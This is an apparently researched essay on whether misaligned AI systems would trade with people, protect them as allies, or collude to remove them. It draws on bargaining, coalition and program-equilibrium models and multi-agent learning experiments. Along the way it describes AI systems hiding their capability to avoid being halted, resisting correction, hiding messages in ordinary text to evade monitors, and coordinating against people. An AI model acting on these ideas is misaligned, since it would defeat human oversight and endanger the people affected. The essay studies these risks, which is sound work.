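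Control over chips, or anything else that AI systems can't get elsewhere, therefore mainly protects the people who have it. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small elite controls such an input and stays above its baseline until independence passes 0.92, even if the AI has no concern for the elite. Everyone else would already need substantial concern from the AI to stay above their baseline at an independence of 0.5. This is because Mohseni assumes they have less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict.

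### Patience doesn't replace dependence

The repeated prisoner's dilemma leads to a similar conclusion. If P is what an AI system gets in each round after people withdraw their cooperation, the earlier condition on w, the weight it gives the next round, becomes

w ≥ 2/(5 − P).

P rises as the system comes to need people less. The required weight is 0.5 when P is 1 and 0.91 when P is 2.8. When P reaches 3, people can no longer punish the system by withdrawing.

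The argument for repeated trade under contract has the same weakness. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades are needed for cooperation to be the better choice. But with discounting, an endless series of payoffs of 3 is worth only 3/(1 − w), which exceeds 5,000 only if the discount factor w is above 0.9994. This may not be a serious obstacle, because with one trade a day, even a system that discounts the future by almost 20% a year would meet the requirement.

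What the attacker can do after winning matters more. In their model, it gets 5,000 and the game ends. Suppose instead that it could go on producing 2.8 a day without people. Peace would then be worth only 0.2 a day more than being alone, and the system would have to discount the future by no more than about 1.5% a year to prefer it. If it could produce 3 a day alone, an attack that it was sure to win would pay however patient it was. (Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves or reproduce, partly because sudden gains in capability could upset the payoffs that keep the peace.)

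Trade could also break down while AI systems still need people. In a two-period version of Mohseni's model, people can halt the move to more independent AI after the first period. They do so if they expect the later bargain to be worse for them than the present one, even when both sides could have gained from continuing. In one worked example, where the AI system has no concern for people, these wasteful halts occur in 65% of the combinations of later independence and bargaining power.

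A binding promise from the system would prevent such halts, but the system would have to make it while people could still enforce it. People would also need to know how capable the system was. If they would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned system gains by hiding its capability, as long as hiding takes little effort and is hard to detect.

### Making a breakdown expensive

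People can have leverage over a system that doesn't need them if they can damage it. Suppose the system loses a fraction γ of its potential output if the two sides fail to agree. The limit on what it will concede then rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. With s at 5, a fully independent system would still leave people better off than before AI if people could destroy more than 20% of its potential output and had enough bargaining power. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AI systems if those systems took over.

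This leverage shrinks as AI grows. If a system's potential output increases tenfold while the damage people can do stays the same, a γ of 0.3 falls to 0.03. The relationship would also be deterrence rather than trade, because the system would do better without people.

Courts and police are the usual deterrent against a breakdown in cooperation, and Hanson relies on them to protect people from much stronger parties. Mohseni replies that if law still restrains AI systems after people have lost their leverage, something other than people must be enforcing it. The enforcer is either another AI system, whose attitude to people then matters, or a constraint inside the AI system itself, which is a form of alignment.

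I would not dismiss Hanson's idea so quickly when there are several rivals.

If AI systems need a common law to protect their property from each other, a system that robs people may lose the trust of its rivals. Because this deterrent would come from other AI systems, it could grow as they grow. But it works only if the rivals regard people's property as covered by the same law. Salib and Goldstein describe a case where a similar restraint failed. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent, and foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. The seizures continued despite the damage to trade.

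Secure property would also protect some people much better than others. *Superintelligence 17* summarizes Bostrom's argument that cheap machine substitutes for workers could push wages below what a person needs to live on, while the owners of capital became very rich. An AI system that bids up the price of land enriches landowners but may ruin their tenants. People without property would depend on charity or redistribution, even if every AI system obeyed the law.

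### Cheap to keep

A rich enough economy might support people with a tiny fraction of its resources. Mohseni's model allows for this, because the share that people need is 1/s. With rivals bidding and a negligible threshold, people come out ahead of their baseline whenever

s × (1 − θ) > 1.

At an independence of 0.9, people lose if s is 5 but gain if s is 20. So they could do well for a long time if their productivity rises faster than AI systems' need for them falls. Mohseni doubts this can continue indefinitely, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far. At an independence of 1, the product is zero however large s is.

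Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the opposing view in a 2024 essay, *The sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. If a system has no concern for people and they can offer it nothing in return, it has a small reason to take Earth's sunlight and no reason to leave it. The reason is small because Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so a system that could capture the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth its light. Even very slight concern for people might change the result, so the argument is strongest against the view that a system would spare them simply because it would lose so little.

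Barnett argues that an AI system that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that if the system can get what it wants without taking anything people have, δ is 0 and people keep their baseline. Trade would end, but people would be no worse off than before AI. The disagreement is therefore about whether a system would want people's land, energy and materials. It could take these without violence by outbidding people who need to buy them.

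### Weak partners in nature

In biology, some weak partners survive alongside much stronger ones. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, descend from organisms that once lived independently. Small cleaner fish feed safely inside the mouths of predators. Salib and Goldstein compare this arrangement to trade between people and powerful AI systems.

Mohseni gives two reasons why such partnerships last. Some last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one, as the predator needs its teeth cleaned. These can end when the need does. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do their essential work, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Other partnerships last because the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction. Most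 mitochondrial genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, and farmers decide which animals breed. People might survive under similar control, but few who hope for lasting trade have that in mind.

These cases show that a weaker partner can survive beside a stronger one, but that survival is a poor measure of how well it is doing. We can't use them to estimate how likely either outcome is with AI. Unlike horses, people can still own land, sign contracts and shape the machines that might replace them.

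### What depends on insatiable goals

Mohseni's premise of insatiable goals is that, as an AI system becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to what people would get from it. The limits on exchange and bidding don't need this premise. They need only the weaker assumption that the system always has some use for more resources. When Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of settings, exchange alone kept both sides above their baselines in 36.8% of them, whether or not the value of the system's output grew with its capability. (That percentage reflects the range of settings and is not a probability.)

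How much the system would need to care about people once trade had ended depends on the premise. For a fully independent system with s at 5, α must be at least 0.24 when capability is 1, and at least 0.97 when capability is 100. Under the premise, the required α approaches 1, or perfect alignment, as capability grows. If the system's goal is satiable, or if people's productivity grows as fast as its capability, the required α stays below some fixed level. The exact values of α depend on the units for the two payoffs, so only the trend means much.

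Even the weaker assumption doesn't hold for a system with a strictly limited goal. If it wanted only a million processors, it would lose nothing by leaving people the rest. Neither system in the opening example has a limited goal, since A wants as much hardware as it can get and B wants the largest possible number. Rivalry could also lead a system with a limited goal to act as if its goal were unlimited. A system that wants only a million processors may need far more to defend them, and how much more depends on what its rivals have.

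Limited goals wouldn't settle everything either, because people may also want the power to correct an AI system, and correction threatens even a modest goal. Mohseni shows that if no amount of consumption could make up for losing all control, a system with overwhelming bargaining power leaves people better off than before AI only if it cares enough about them to accept correction. The more often people would correct the system, the more it has to care about them.

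## Would rival AI systems side with people or with each other?

People who have little left to sell could still be useful allies. If A and B in the opening example were almost equally strong, people's support might decide which of them won, so each would have a reason to treat people well. But A and B could also join forces, take what people own and divide it between themselves.

### Why AI systems might want people as allies

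Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity to a small state. Small states often gain influence by joining multilateral coalitions, and people might do the same even if most AI systems were misaligned. The comparison doesn't explain why the stronger members would let people in, or keep them in after the coalition had won.

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter from a book on voluntary cooperation, proposes checks and balances. The US Constitution set institutions with conflicting aims against one another and gave each official as little power as the job required. The chapter recommends something similar for AI, with many specialised systems that need each other's services. Each would be a small part of the whole, so it would benefit from rules that let it deal safely with the others. If the same rules covered people, a system's goals would matter much less, since it could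 get resources only from parties willing to deal with it. The arrangement fails if one party becomes nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. The chapter also acknowledges that AI systems might cooperate with each other better than people do, because they are better at making binding commitments. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because checks and balances do little good if the parties meant to check each other can settle privately.

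A reader commenting on the online post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives another reason for hope. Some AI systems would probably be partly aligned, and they would naturally unite around human welfare because it is the one goal they would share. Fully misaligned systems, with no shared goal, might form a counter-coalition out of necessity, but they would fight each other if they won. The reader compares the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

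The war fits this argument badly. The Allies included the Soviet Union, a dictatorship that the democracies sided with out of necessity. Poland, which Britain had gone to war to defend, ended up under Soviet control. The argument also assumes that some systems already care about people, so it is little reassurance if all of them are wholly misaligned.

### Why they might prefer each other

The post itself argues the opposite, pointing out that oligarchs who hate and fear each other still manage to exploit a population together. It says this is because powerful parties communicate faster and more precisely with each other than with weak ones. They therefore get through more rounds of negotiation, and in each round they protect their own interests at the expense of those who are absent.

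In the post's main example, two hostile industrial nations want a tribe's land. The tribe knows the territory and offers to help one nation trap the other in exchange for protection. The nation takes the offer seriously, but it meets its rival many times before it next meets the tribe, and in one of those talks it hints at the offer to gain an advantage. The rival grows suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work. The rival then makes a counter-offer that the tribe could never match, and the two nations divide the land. They can reach this deal without liking or trusting each other more than they do the tribe. Similarly, AI systems A and B could exchange thousands of proposals while a town council was still drafting its reply to the first.

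*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also expects AI systems to collude whenever they can achieve their goals more easily at people's expense. It suggests that fast communication, tools for inspecting each other's internal workings and better decision-making could help them avoid the prisoner's dilemmas that trap people.

AI systems might collude while people are supervising them by hiding messages in ordinary text. Foresight Institute describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI system had bad news about Microsoft that it was not allowed to reveal. When it was asked about investing in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI system understood the warning. People could reward a system for reporting such messages, but the first hidden message it read might be a persuasive argument for siding with the other AI systems.

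Colonial history partly supports the argument from faster negotiation. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers that distrusted each other agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. But Siam (now Thailand) stayed independent, despite losing land to both Britain and France, partly because the two empires wanted a buffer between their colonies. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, played Britain and France against each other in North America for decades, but lost much of their leverage after France gave up Canada in 1763. Rivalry between strong powers has sometimes protected weaker ones, but usually only while the rivals remained roughly balanced.

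Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think that playing AI systems against each other would fail once the systems were capable enough to matter. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they imagine a few children who supposedly govern a city of sociopaths split into warring factions. The children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the children to lose power as soon as the sociopaths can simply take the chest. They think misaligned systems would have the most reason to collude if people used them to help build an aligned superintelligence, because success would end the systems' chance of controlling the future.

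Fast communication helps AI systems more with repeated collusion than with collusion that happens only once. With the payoffs used earlier, lasting cooperation requires a weight of at least 0.5 on the next round. Two systems that give next year a weight of 0.4 relative to this year would therefore both defect if they dealt with each other once a year. If they dealt with each other every month, the weight on the next round would be about 0.93, and cooperation could last. Frequent contact could therefore help AI systems fix prices or keep quiet about each other's misconduct. But they can remove people and divide the proceeds only once, and a system that betrays its partner at that point may never face punishment, however quickly the two can talk.

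### When nobody can make a binding promise

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008) studied this problem of trust in *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies*. They had in mind political systems where no institution can hold the powerful to their promises. In the simplest version of their model:

- Each party has a fixed strength, and a group with more than half of the total strength can remove everyone else for good.
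- Those who remain share all the resources in proportion to their strength.
- Nobody can commit to anything, so the winners may go on to remove some of their own members by the same rule.

The parties foresee these later removals, so none will join a group that would remove it. A group is stable if it contains no smaller group that is both strong enough to take over and stable itself. If several stable groups could take over, the one with the least total strength does so, because any two groups with more than half of the total strength have a member in common, and that member gets a larger share in the weaker group. If no stable group can take over, everyone stays.

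A pair is almost never stable, because the stronger member can remove the weaker one. This can protect a third party.

Suppose AI system A has a strength of 20, AI system B has 18 and people together have 3. A and B could easily remove people, but A would then remove B, so B refuses to take part. People won't join either system against the other, because the winner would then remove them. A can't win alone because its strength is just under half the total of 41, so all three remain. The table shows how the result changes with people's strength and with more AI systems.

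| Strengths of the AI systems | People's strength | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| A 20, B 18 | 3 | A, B and people |
| A 20, B 18 | 1 | A |
| A 20, B 18, C 16 | 1 | A, B and C |
| A 20, B 18, C 16 | 3 | B, C and people |
| A 20, B 18, C 16, D 14, E 12 | 3 | C, D and E |

With two AI systems, people are safe only if their strength is greater than the difference in strength between the systems. If people have a strength of 1 and system A is 2 stronger than system B, people and B together are still weaker than A, so A removes both.

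Adding C gives the AI systems a way to do without people. No one of A, B and C is as strong as the other two together, and a pair that removed the third would leave its weaker member exposed to the stronger one. The three can therefore remove people and still be safe from one another. But when people have a strength of 3, B and C can do better by joining with people to remove A, since together they have 37 of the total strength of 57. B would then hold 49% of the resources, compared with 33% in a coalition with A and C. B couldn't remove C and people, whose combined strength of 19 is greater than its own, and C wouldn't help B remove people because C would then face B alone.

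In this case the strongest party, A, loses. If A could cut its own strength to 17, it would rule with C and people, and B would lose instead. Having more rivals doesn't make people safer either. With D and E added, the three weakest AI systems have 42 of the total strength of 83, just enough to take over, and they form a stable group without people.

Powerful AI systems may protect people because the systems cannot trust each other. None of the AI systems in the model cares about people, and people have little power of their own. They survive when removing them would leave a stronger party unable to defend itself against another.

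This protection is fragile. If A and B each become ten times stronger while people do not, the gap between the systems grows from 2 to 20, and people are too weak to close it. For them to matter again, B would have to come within about 1.5% of A's strength. Even if people survive, they may keep little. With A at 20 and B at 18, they keep 3/41 of the resources, or about 7%. Whether they would be better off than before AI depends on what they can do with that share.

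The result also changes if defence is easier than attack. Suppose a group needs more than 60% of the total strength to remove the others. A has only 53% of A and B's combined strength, so B no longer has to fear that A will remove it once people are gone. The two can then safely remove people, who have 7% of the total. In the lag-attack-defence model, effective defences help several AI systems survive. The coalition model suggests that the same defences could make it safe for the survivors to turn on people, unless people can defend themselves equally well.

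This model gives more support to the hope that partly aligned systems will protect people. In the case where A, B and C remove people, who have a strength of 1, suppose instead that C cares enough about people never to turn on them. C and people then act as one party with a strength of 17, facing A at 20 and B at 18. No pair of these parties is stable, so everyone remains. A single partly aligned system protects people here, even though the two stronger systems have no concern for them, because C's own goals keep it loyal without a promise.

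Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about an aligned superintelligence also fits the model. Suppose that people are about to complete one, which would raise their strength from 3 to 50 and let them remove both A and B. B will lose everything to people if it waits, and it expects to lose everything to A if it helps A remove people now. B therefore no longer has a reason to protect people, and even a small chance that A would spare it could persuade it to help A. People could change B's mind by promising it a share of the future, but only if B believed them.

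### If the AI systems can bind themselves

*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), an economics paper, assumes the opposite about promises. A coalition that signs an agreement acts as a single player within the area the agreement covers, and its members never renegotiate the division they agreed on. If A and B can make such an agreement, they become one party with a strength of 38, and people's strength of 3 no longer matters. A's share rises from 49% to 53% and B's from 44% to 47%, with both gains coming entirely from people's share.

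The result depends heavily on who can make these agreements. If people could also make and receive binding promises, B could ally with them against A. Together they would have just over half of the total strength (21 of 41). If they shared the gains in proportion to strength, B would get 86% and people 14%, about twice what people get when nobody can commit. A would then have a reason to offer people even more. People would be valuable because they could decide the outcome, as the hope about alliances assumes.

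This advantage can disappear when there are more AI systems. If C has 16, B and C together have 34 of the total 57, so they can win without people. Binding agreements open to everyone would help people most when no group of AI systems could win without people.

B must be very confident that A will keep its word before making a deal. Without a deal, B gets 18/41 of the resources. With one, it gets 18/38 if A complies and nothing if A doesn't. Joining A is therefore worthwhile only if B is at least 38/41, or about 93%, sure that A will comply. The threshold is this high because there is so little to take from people. If people owned half of everything but were still too weak to defend it, they would be a more tempting target, because B would need to be only 50% sure.

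### Programs that read each other

A and B might be able to trust each other that much if each could read the other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this idea in 2004 as program equilibrium. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action on that player's behalf. A pair of programs is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

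*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can solve a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Tennenholtz's program, which later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit this program, each gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than to submit the same program.

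CliqueBot is impractical because a single extra space in the other program's code makes it defect. Bárász and colleagues (2014) used programs that search for mathematical proofs instead. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It might seem that two FairBots would wait for each other for ever, but they cooperate, by the following argument:

1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, so P will be true.
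2. The programs' own logic can prove step 1, that if P is provable then P is true.
3. According to Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
4. P therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

FairBot can't be exploited, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that a similar program works even if it limits its search for a proof, as long as the limit is high enough.

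A and B could each write a program that joins the attack on people and shares the proceeds if it can prove that the other will do the same. B would then no longer have to fear being attacked next. But this arrangement, called program equilibrium, could also support an agreement that included people. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), programs like these can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, so the mathematics doesn't determine which agreement the players choose.

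Today's most capable AI systems are built from neural networks, which make such agreements much harder. A network's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and nobody knows how to prove from them that a large model will keep a promise. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, contrast these opaque weights with ordinary code, which others can inspect and test. They gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would always cooperate over ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they scrambled all the names in the code.

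A system only 88% sure of its partner would still refuse the deal between A and B. The strategies were also ordinary programs that weren't written to mislead the models reading them. Models have improved since then, but getting better at reading code doesn't enable them to read neural weights. The language models also did significantly worse on strategies that involved chance, and AI systems often choose their outputs partly at random.

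Even if A could read B's weights perfectly, it couldn't tell whether B was running them. B could show A one model and use another, or its developer could retrain it the following week. A would need some way to inspect B's hardware and to stop anyone from changing the model later. Companies also keep the weights of their leading models secret, so most AI systems can't show them to rivals.

These obstacles might not prevent every deal. Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, where each program has only a belief about what the other program is. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency let equilibria sustain more cooperation, and it also led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population. They treat this cooperation as a model of collusion, and suggest people could limit collusion by controlling what AI systems can learn about each other.

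Two AI systems could also make a deal without reading each other's weights by placing resources under the control of a short, readable program. Foresight Institute describes a simple version, in which Alice's software agent releases her contribution to a project if Bob's contribution arrives by Friday. A and B could use this method to exchange money or computing time, but it would be much less useful for enforcing a promise not to attack, because B could break that promise with resources the program didn't control.

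### Building a joint successor

The post on AGIs allying against humans describes a more ambitious agreement, in which A and B could build a new AI system that served both their goals and hand all their resources to it, instead of watching each other forever. The new system would give each goal an agreed weight, perhaps in proportion to A's and B's strength. If the handover succeeded, neither would have to rely on the other's promises afterwards.

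The builders would first have to solve the alignment problem, so that they could know the successor had the agreed goals. According to the post, superintelligent systems could probably do this even though people hadn't. The post acknowledges that either party might try to sabotage the project in its own favour, but notes that people sometimes cooperate on international treaties and suggests that cryptography might offer stronger guarantees.

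The handover would be dangerous because if A gave up its resources first, B could keep its own and attack. They could transfer a little at a time, but each would still need to know that the other wasn't hiding anything. Specifying the weights could also be difficult. If the value of each goal rose steadily with resources, a successor that maximised their weighted sum would spend everything on whichever goal gave more value per unit, and the other party would get nothing. A and B would probably have to agree on shares of the resources instead of weights.

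According to the post, people could not join such an agreement because they could not check whether the successor had their values. A system that knew how to solve this problem would have no reason to tell them, since people would then get a share too.

People may be able to check more than this suggests, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Duclaux and colleagues used Lean, a program that can check proofs written by someone else. People could therefore verify some guarantees that they could never have produced, but they would need to know exactly which guarantee to ask for. A guarantee that a system will never send more than a certain amount of power to its data centres is easy to understand, but nobody can yet write down a precise statement that a system will treat people well.

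### Agreeing without talking

The post also argues that AI systems could cooperate with each other without communicating. Better reasoners make more accurate predictions, and there is only one reality to predict, so very capable systems should think more and more alike. Each could then predict what the others would do by examining its own reasoning. If one decided to cooperate with the others against people, it could expect them to make the same decision. People would be left out because they can't follow the systems' reasoning closely enough to take part.

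The prisoner's dilemma shows how much similarity this would take. Let q be the chance that B makes the same choice as A, whichever choice A makes. If A treats its own choice as evidence about B's, it expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperation is better when

3q > 5 − 4q, which means q > 5/7, or about 71%.

But A might instead consider only what its choice causes. A's choice doesn't change what B does, and A gets more by defecting whatever B does, so A defects even if q is 1. Two identical systems that reason this way will both defect, and each will have correctly predicted that the other would. The argument therefore holds only if the AI systems are similar and also share a particular theory of how to make decisions. The post predicts that they will adopt such a theory because systems that do get better results with one another. Philosophers still disagree about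 whether that is a good enough reason.

A and B are also in different positions in the coalition example, because after they remove people, A can safely betray B but B can't betray A. It isn't clear what "the same choice" would mean for them, so B has less reason to think that its own loyalty is evidence of A's.

### Copies and models trained alike

Two copies of the same model would resemble each other more than any other pair of systems, but they could still be rivals, depending on what they want. If both want the world to contain as many processors as possible, neither cares which of them builds the processors, so they are in effect one party. But B, from the opening example, wants the highest possible figure in its own fund's accounts. A copy of B that ran another fund would want the same for that fund, so the two would compete for the same money. They would be rivals who could predict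 each other very well.

Models from different developers are less alike, but several studies have found that they make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of questions, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. If two models erred independently on a question with four equally tempting options, they would choose the same wrong answer only a third of the time. More accurate models tended to agree more on wrong answers, as did models with shared characteristics.

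*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.83 between the errors of 15 small models making rough numerical estimates, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding about shared characteristics. Training on similar text may matter more for this task than having the same developer.

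The link between accuracy and agreement slightly supports the claim that better reasoners think alike. But a correlation of 0.77 between forecasting errors doesn't mean a 77% chance of making the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. The models also had nothing to gain or lose in these studies, and GPT-4o is much weaker than today's leading models. Shared mistakes could even make collusion harder, for instance if both systems misjudged whether an attack would succeed.

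The studies are more relevant to whether AI systems would be useful allies. If people rely on one system to warn them about another, the two may overlook the same danger without any collusion. The studies don't show that the models have the same goals, which would make them a single party in the coalition model. If B and C turned out to share a goal, they would together have 34 of the total strength of 57 and could remove both A and the people who had expected to be their allies.

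## Do learning agents that follow only their own reward come to cooperate?

The coalition models describe parties that foresee every later move. To study agents without that foresight, researchers train small agents together in simple games, using multi-agent reinforcement learning. If the agents start with no concern for one another, their behaviour shows what they can learn from their own rewards.

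### Turning a dilemma into a game

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating and defecting are single choices. In practice, a system trying to push its rival off a power grid would have to learn how to do it, one small step at a time. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built games in which agents have to learn cooperation and defection as whole ways of playing. They call these games sequential social dilemmas.

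To check that a game is a dilemma, they train some agents under conditions that produce peaceful play and others under conditions that produce aggressive play. They then match the agents against each other and record four average rewards. R is what each gets if both cooperate, P is what each gets if both defect, T is what a defector gets from a cooperator, and S is what that cooperator gets. The game is a social dilemma if

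R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

Agents may defect out of greed if T > R and out of fear if P > S. The earlier payoffs for A and B (R = 3, P = 1, T = 5, S = 0) meet every condition, so A and B have both motives.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back and are worth 1 each. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Firing earns nothing, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself. Leibo and colleagues let agents practise for 40 million steps under different conditions. The agents learned to fire often when apples grew back slowly or a removed agent stayed out for longer, and they fired less when apples were plentiful.

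In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both earn more if they are close together when one of them catches it. The wolves learned to hunt together more often when this bonus was larger.

Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks being better at learning difficult strategies. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. Both sizes were tiny by current standards (the default network had two layers of 32 units), but the result is a reason not to assume that more capable agents will be more cooperative.

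Patience helps cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in both of these games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. In Gathering, firing the beam takes time now but brings extra apples later, so patient agents have more reason to do it. They left each other alone only when apples were very abundant, because neither could have collected the other's share anyway. An agent fast enough to collect all the apples would presumably have a reason to fire again.

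### Why independent learners drift to defection

The agents in these games learn independently, so each treats the other as part of its environment. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes two difficulties with this. First, the environment keeps changing because the other agent is also learning. Second, most games of any complexity have many equilibria, and nothing steers independent learners towards a good one.

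A simplified example shows why they so often end up in a bad one. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma over and over. B cooperates with probability y in every round. A cooperates with probability p if B cooperated in the previous round, and always defects if B defected. A higher p therefore means that A does more to reward B's cooperation. Their average payoffs per round are

A: 1 + 4y − py − py²

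B: 1 − y + 4py − py².

Let p and y both start at 0.5. If B's behaviour stayed the same, A's payoff would fall as p rose, at a rate of 0.75 per unit of p, so A learns to reward B less. It doesn't take into account that its rewards keep B cooperating. B at first learns to cooperate more, because A still rewards it enough to make this worthwhile. But once p has fallen to about a third, B does better by cooperating less, and the two end up in mutual defection.

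In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues found the same drift in agents with a wider choice of strategies. Their agents could learn a different chance of cooperating after each possible result of the previous round. Independent learners that started with random strategies usually ended in mutual defection, even though the game had no final round.

### An agent that expects its partner to learn

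Their remedy, called LOLA, is to let an agent take its partner's learning into account. In the example, suppose that A adjusts its strategy by 0.1 times the slope of its payoff, and expects B to adjust by 0.2 times the slope of B's. One update then works as follows:

1. A calculates what a higher p would do to its payoff if B didn't change. The slope is −0.75. An independent learner stops here and cuts p from 0.5 to 0.425.
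2. A calculates what it would gain if B cooperated more. That slope is 3.
3. A calculates how p affects B's incentive to cooperate. For each unit that p rises, the slope of B's payoff rises by 3.
4. B will move by 0.2 times its own slope, so the gain to A through B's learning is 3 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.8 per unit of p.
5. A adds the direct effect to the effect through B, which gives −0.75 + 1.8 = 1.05. It multiplies this by 0.1 and raises p to 0.605.

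In general, let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' payoffs, θ₁ and θ₂ the numbers that define their strategies, and δ and η the sizes of their learning steps. The LOLA update is

change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The part before the plus sign is all that an independent learner uses.

When two LOLA agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they learned something close to tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Their rewards did not include the partner's welfare, so this cooperation emerged from self-interest. LOLA agents also earned more than independent learners when paired with them, and had the highest average reward in a tournament against several other learning methods. The basic version needs access to the partner's strategy parameters, but Foerster and colleagues also built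 one that estimates them from the partner's behaviour.

A can also use this foresight to exploit B. Suppose B now always cooperates, and A lowers p to 0.6. B still does best by cooperating every time, because it would lose too many of A's rewards if it cooperated less often. A gets 3.8 a round and B gets 1.8. B gets more than the 1 it would get under mutual defection, but A takes most of the gain from cooperating. B is easy to exploit because it can only choose how often to cooperate. If it could make its cooperation depend on A's, it could demand better terms. People who adapted slowly and predictably to an AI system might likewise benefit from dealing with it but receive little of what they helped to produce.

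LOLA also assumes that its partner is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant", since each acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes some of LOLA's failures to this arrogance, because the agents proceed as if their partners will comply. Two rival AI systems could likewise each wrongly assume that the other will comply.

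Meulemans and colleagues don't have to assume how the partner learns. Their agent remembers a long series of games and can detect how its partner's play changes from one game to the next. An independent learner credits an action only with the rewards that follow in the same game, while the learning-aware agent also credits it with rewards in later games, because the action may have changed what the partner learned. It averages those later rewards over all the games the two play in parallel, since the partner learns from the whole batch.

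According to Meulemans and colleagues, this method led to cooperation and high rewards in standard social dilemmas, and did significantly better than earlier methods that also work without a model of the game. One of the harder tests was a small version of the game Clean Up, in which two agents eat apples that stop growing unless someone cleans a polluted river, and cleaning brings no reward. Here too the agent is trained only on its own reward, and the method is designed to shape the partner's learning to the agent's advantage. Meulemans and colleagues also note that in earlier work, adding one such agent to a group of independent learners often made everyone better off. That is encouraging, but it depends on the partner having enough to offer to make shaping it worthwhile.

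### Building concern into the reward

Instead of giving an agent more foresight, a designer can change what it wants. Hughes and colleagues did this in 2018 with inequity aversion, a dislike of earning either more or less than others. With two agents, each one learns from

its own reward − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far it is ahead itself),

where "ahead" refers to a running total of recent rewards. Suppose A has lately earned 8 and B has earned 2. If β is 0.5, A loses 3 from its reward for being ahead by 6. This gives it a reason to do some of the unpaid work, such as cleaning the river. The other weight, α, gives an agent that has fallen behind a reason to punish those ahead of it.

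Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined a preference for fairness with plain altruism. In their main experiments, each of two agents put a weight of 0.3 on its own future rewards and 0.7 on its partner's. They compared these agents with selfish agents, inequity-averse agents, and agents that each received the pair's average reward. In a hard version of Clean Up, where half of cleaning attempts failed, both altruistic agents learned to clean in nine runs out of ten, compared with two out of ten for the inequity-averse pair. In every run with selfish or average-reward agents, one agent ended up cleaning while the other ate.

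The altruistic pairs also collected the most apples, both in this game and in Harvest, where agents must leave some apples uneaten so that more will grow. But they tended not to punish free riders. Wei and colleagues did not pair them with selfish agents, which might have taken advantage of this.

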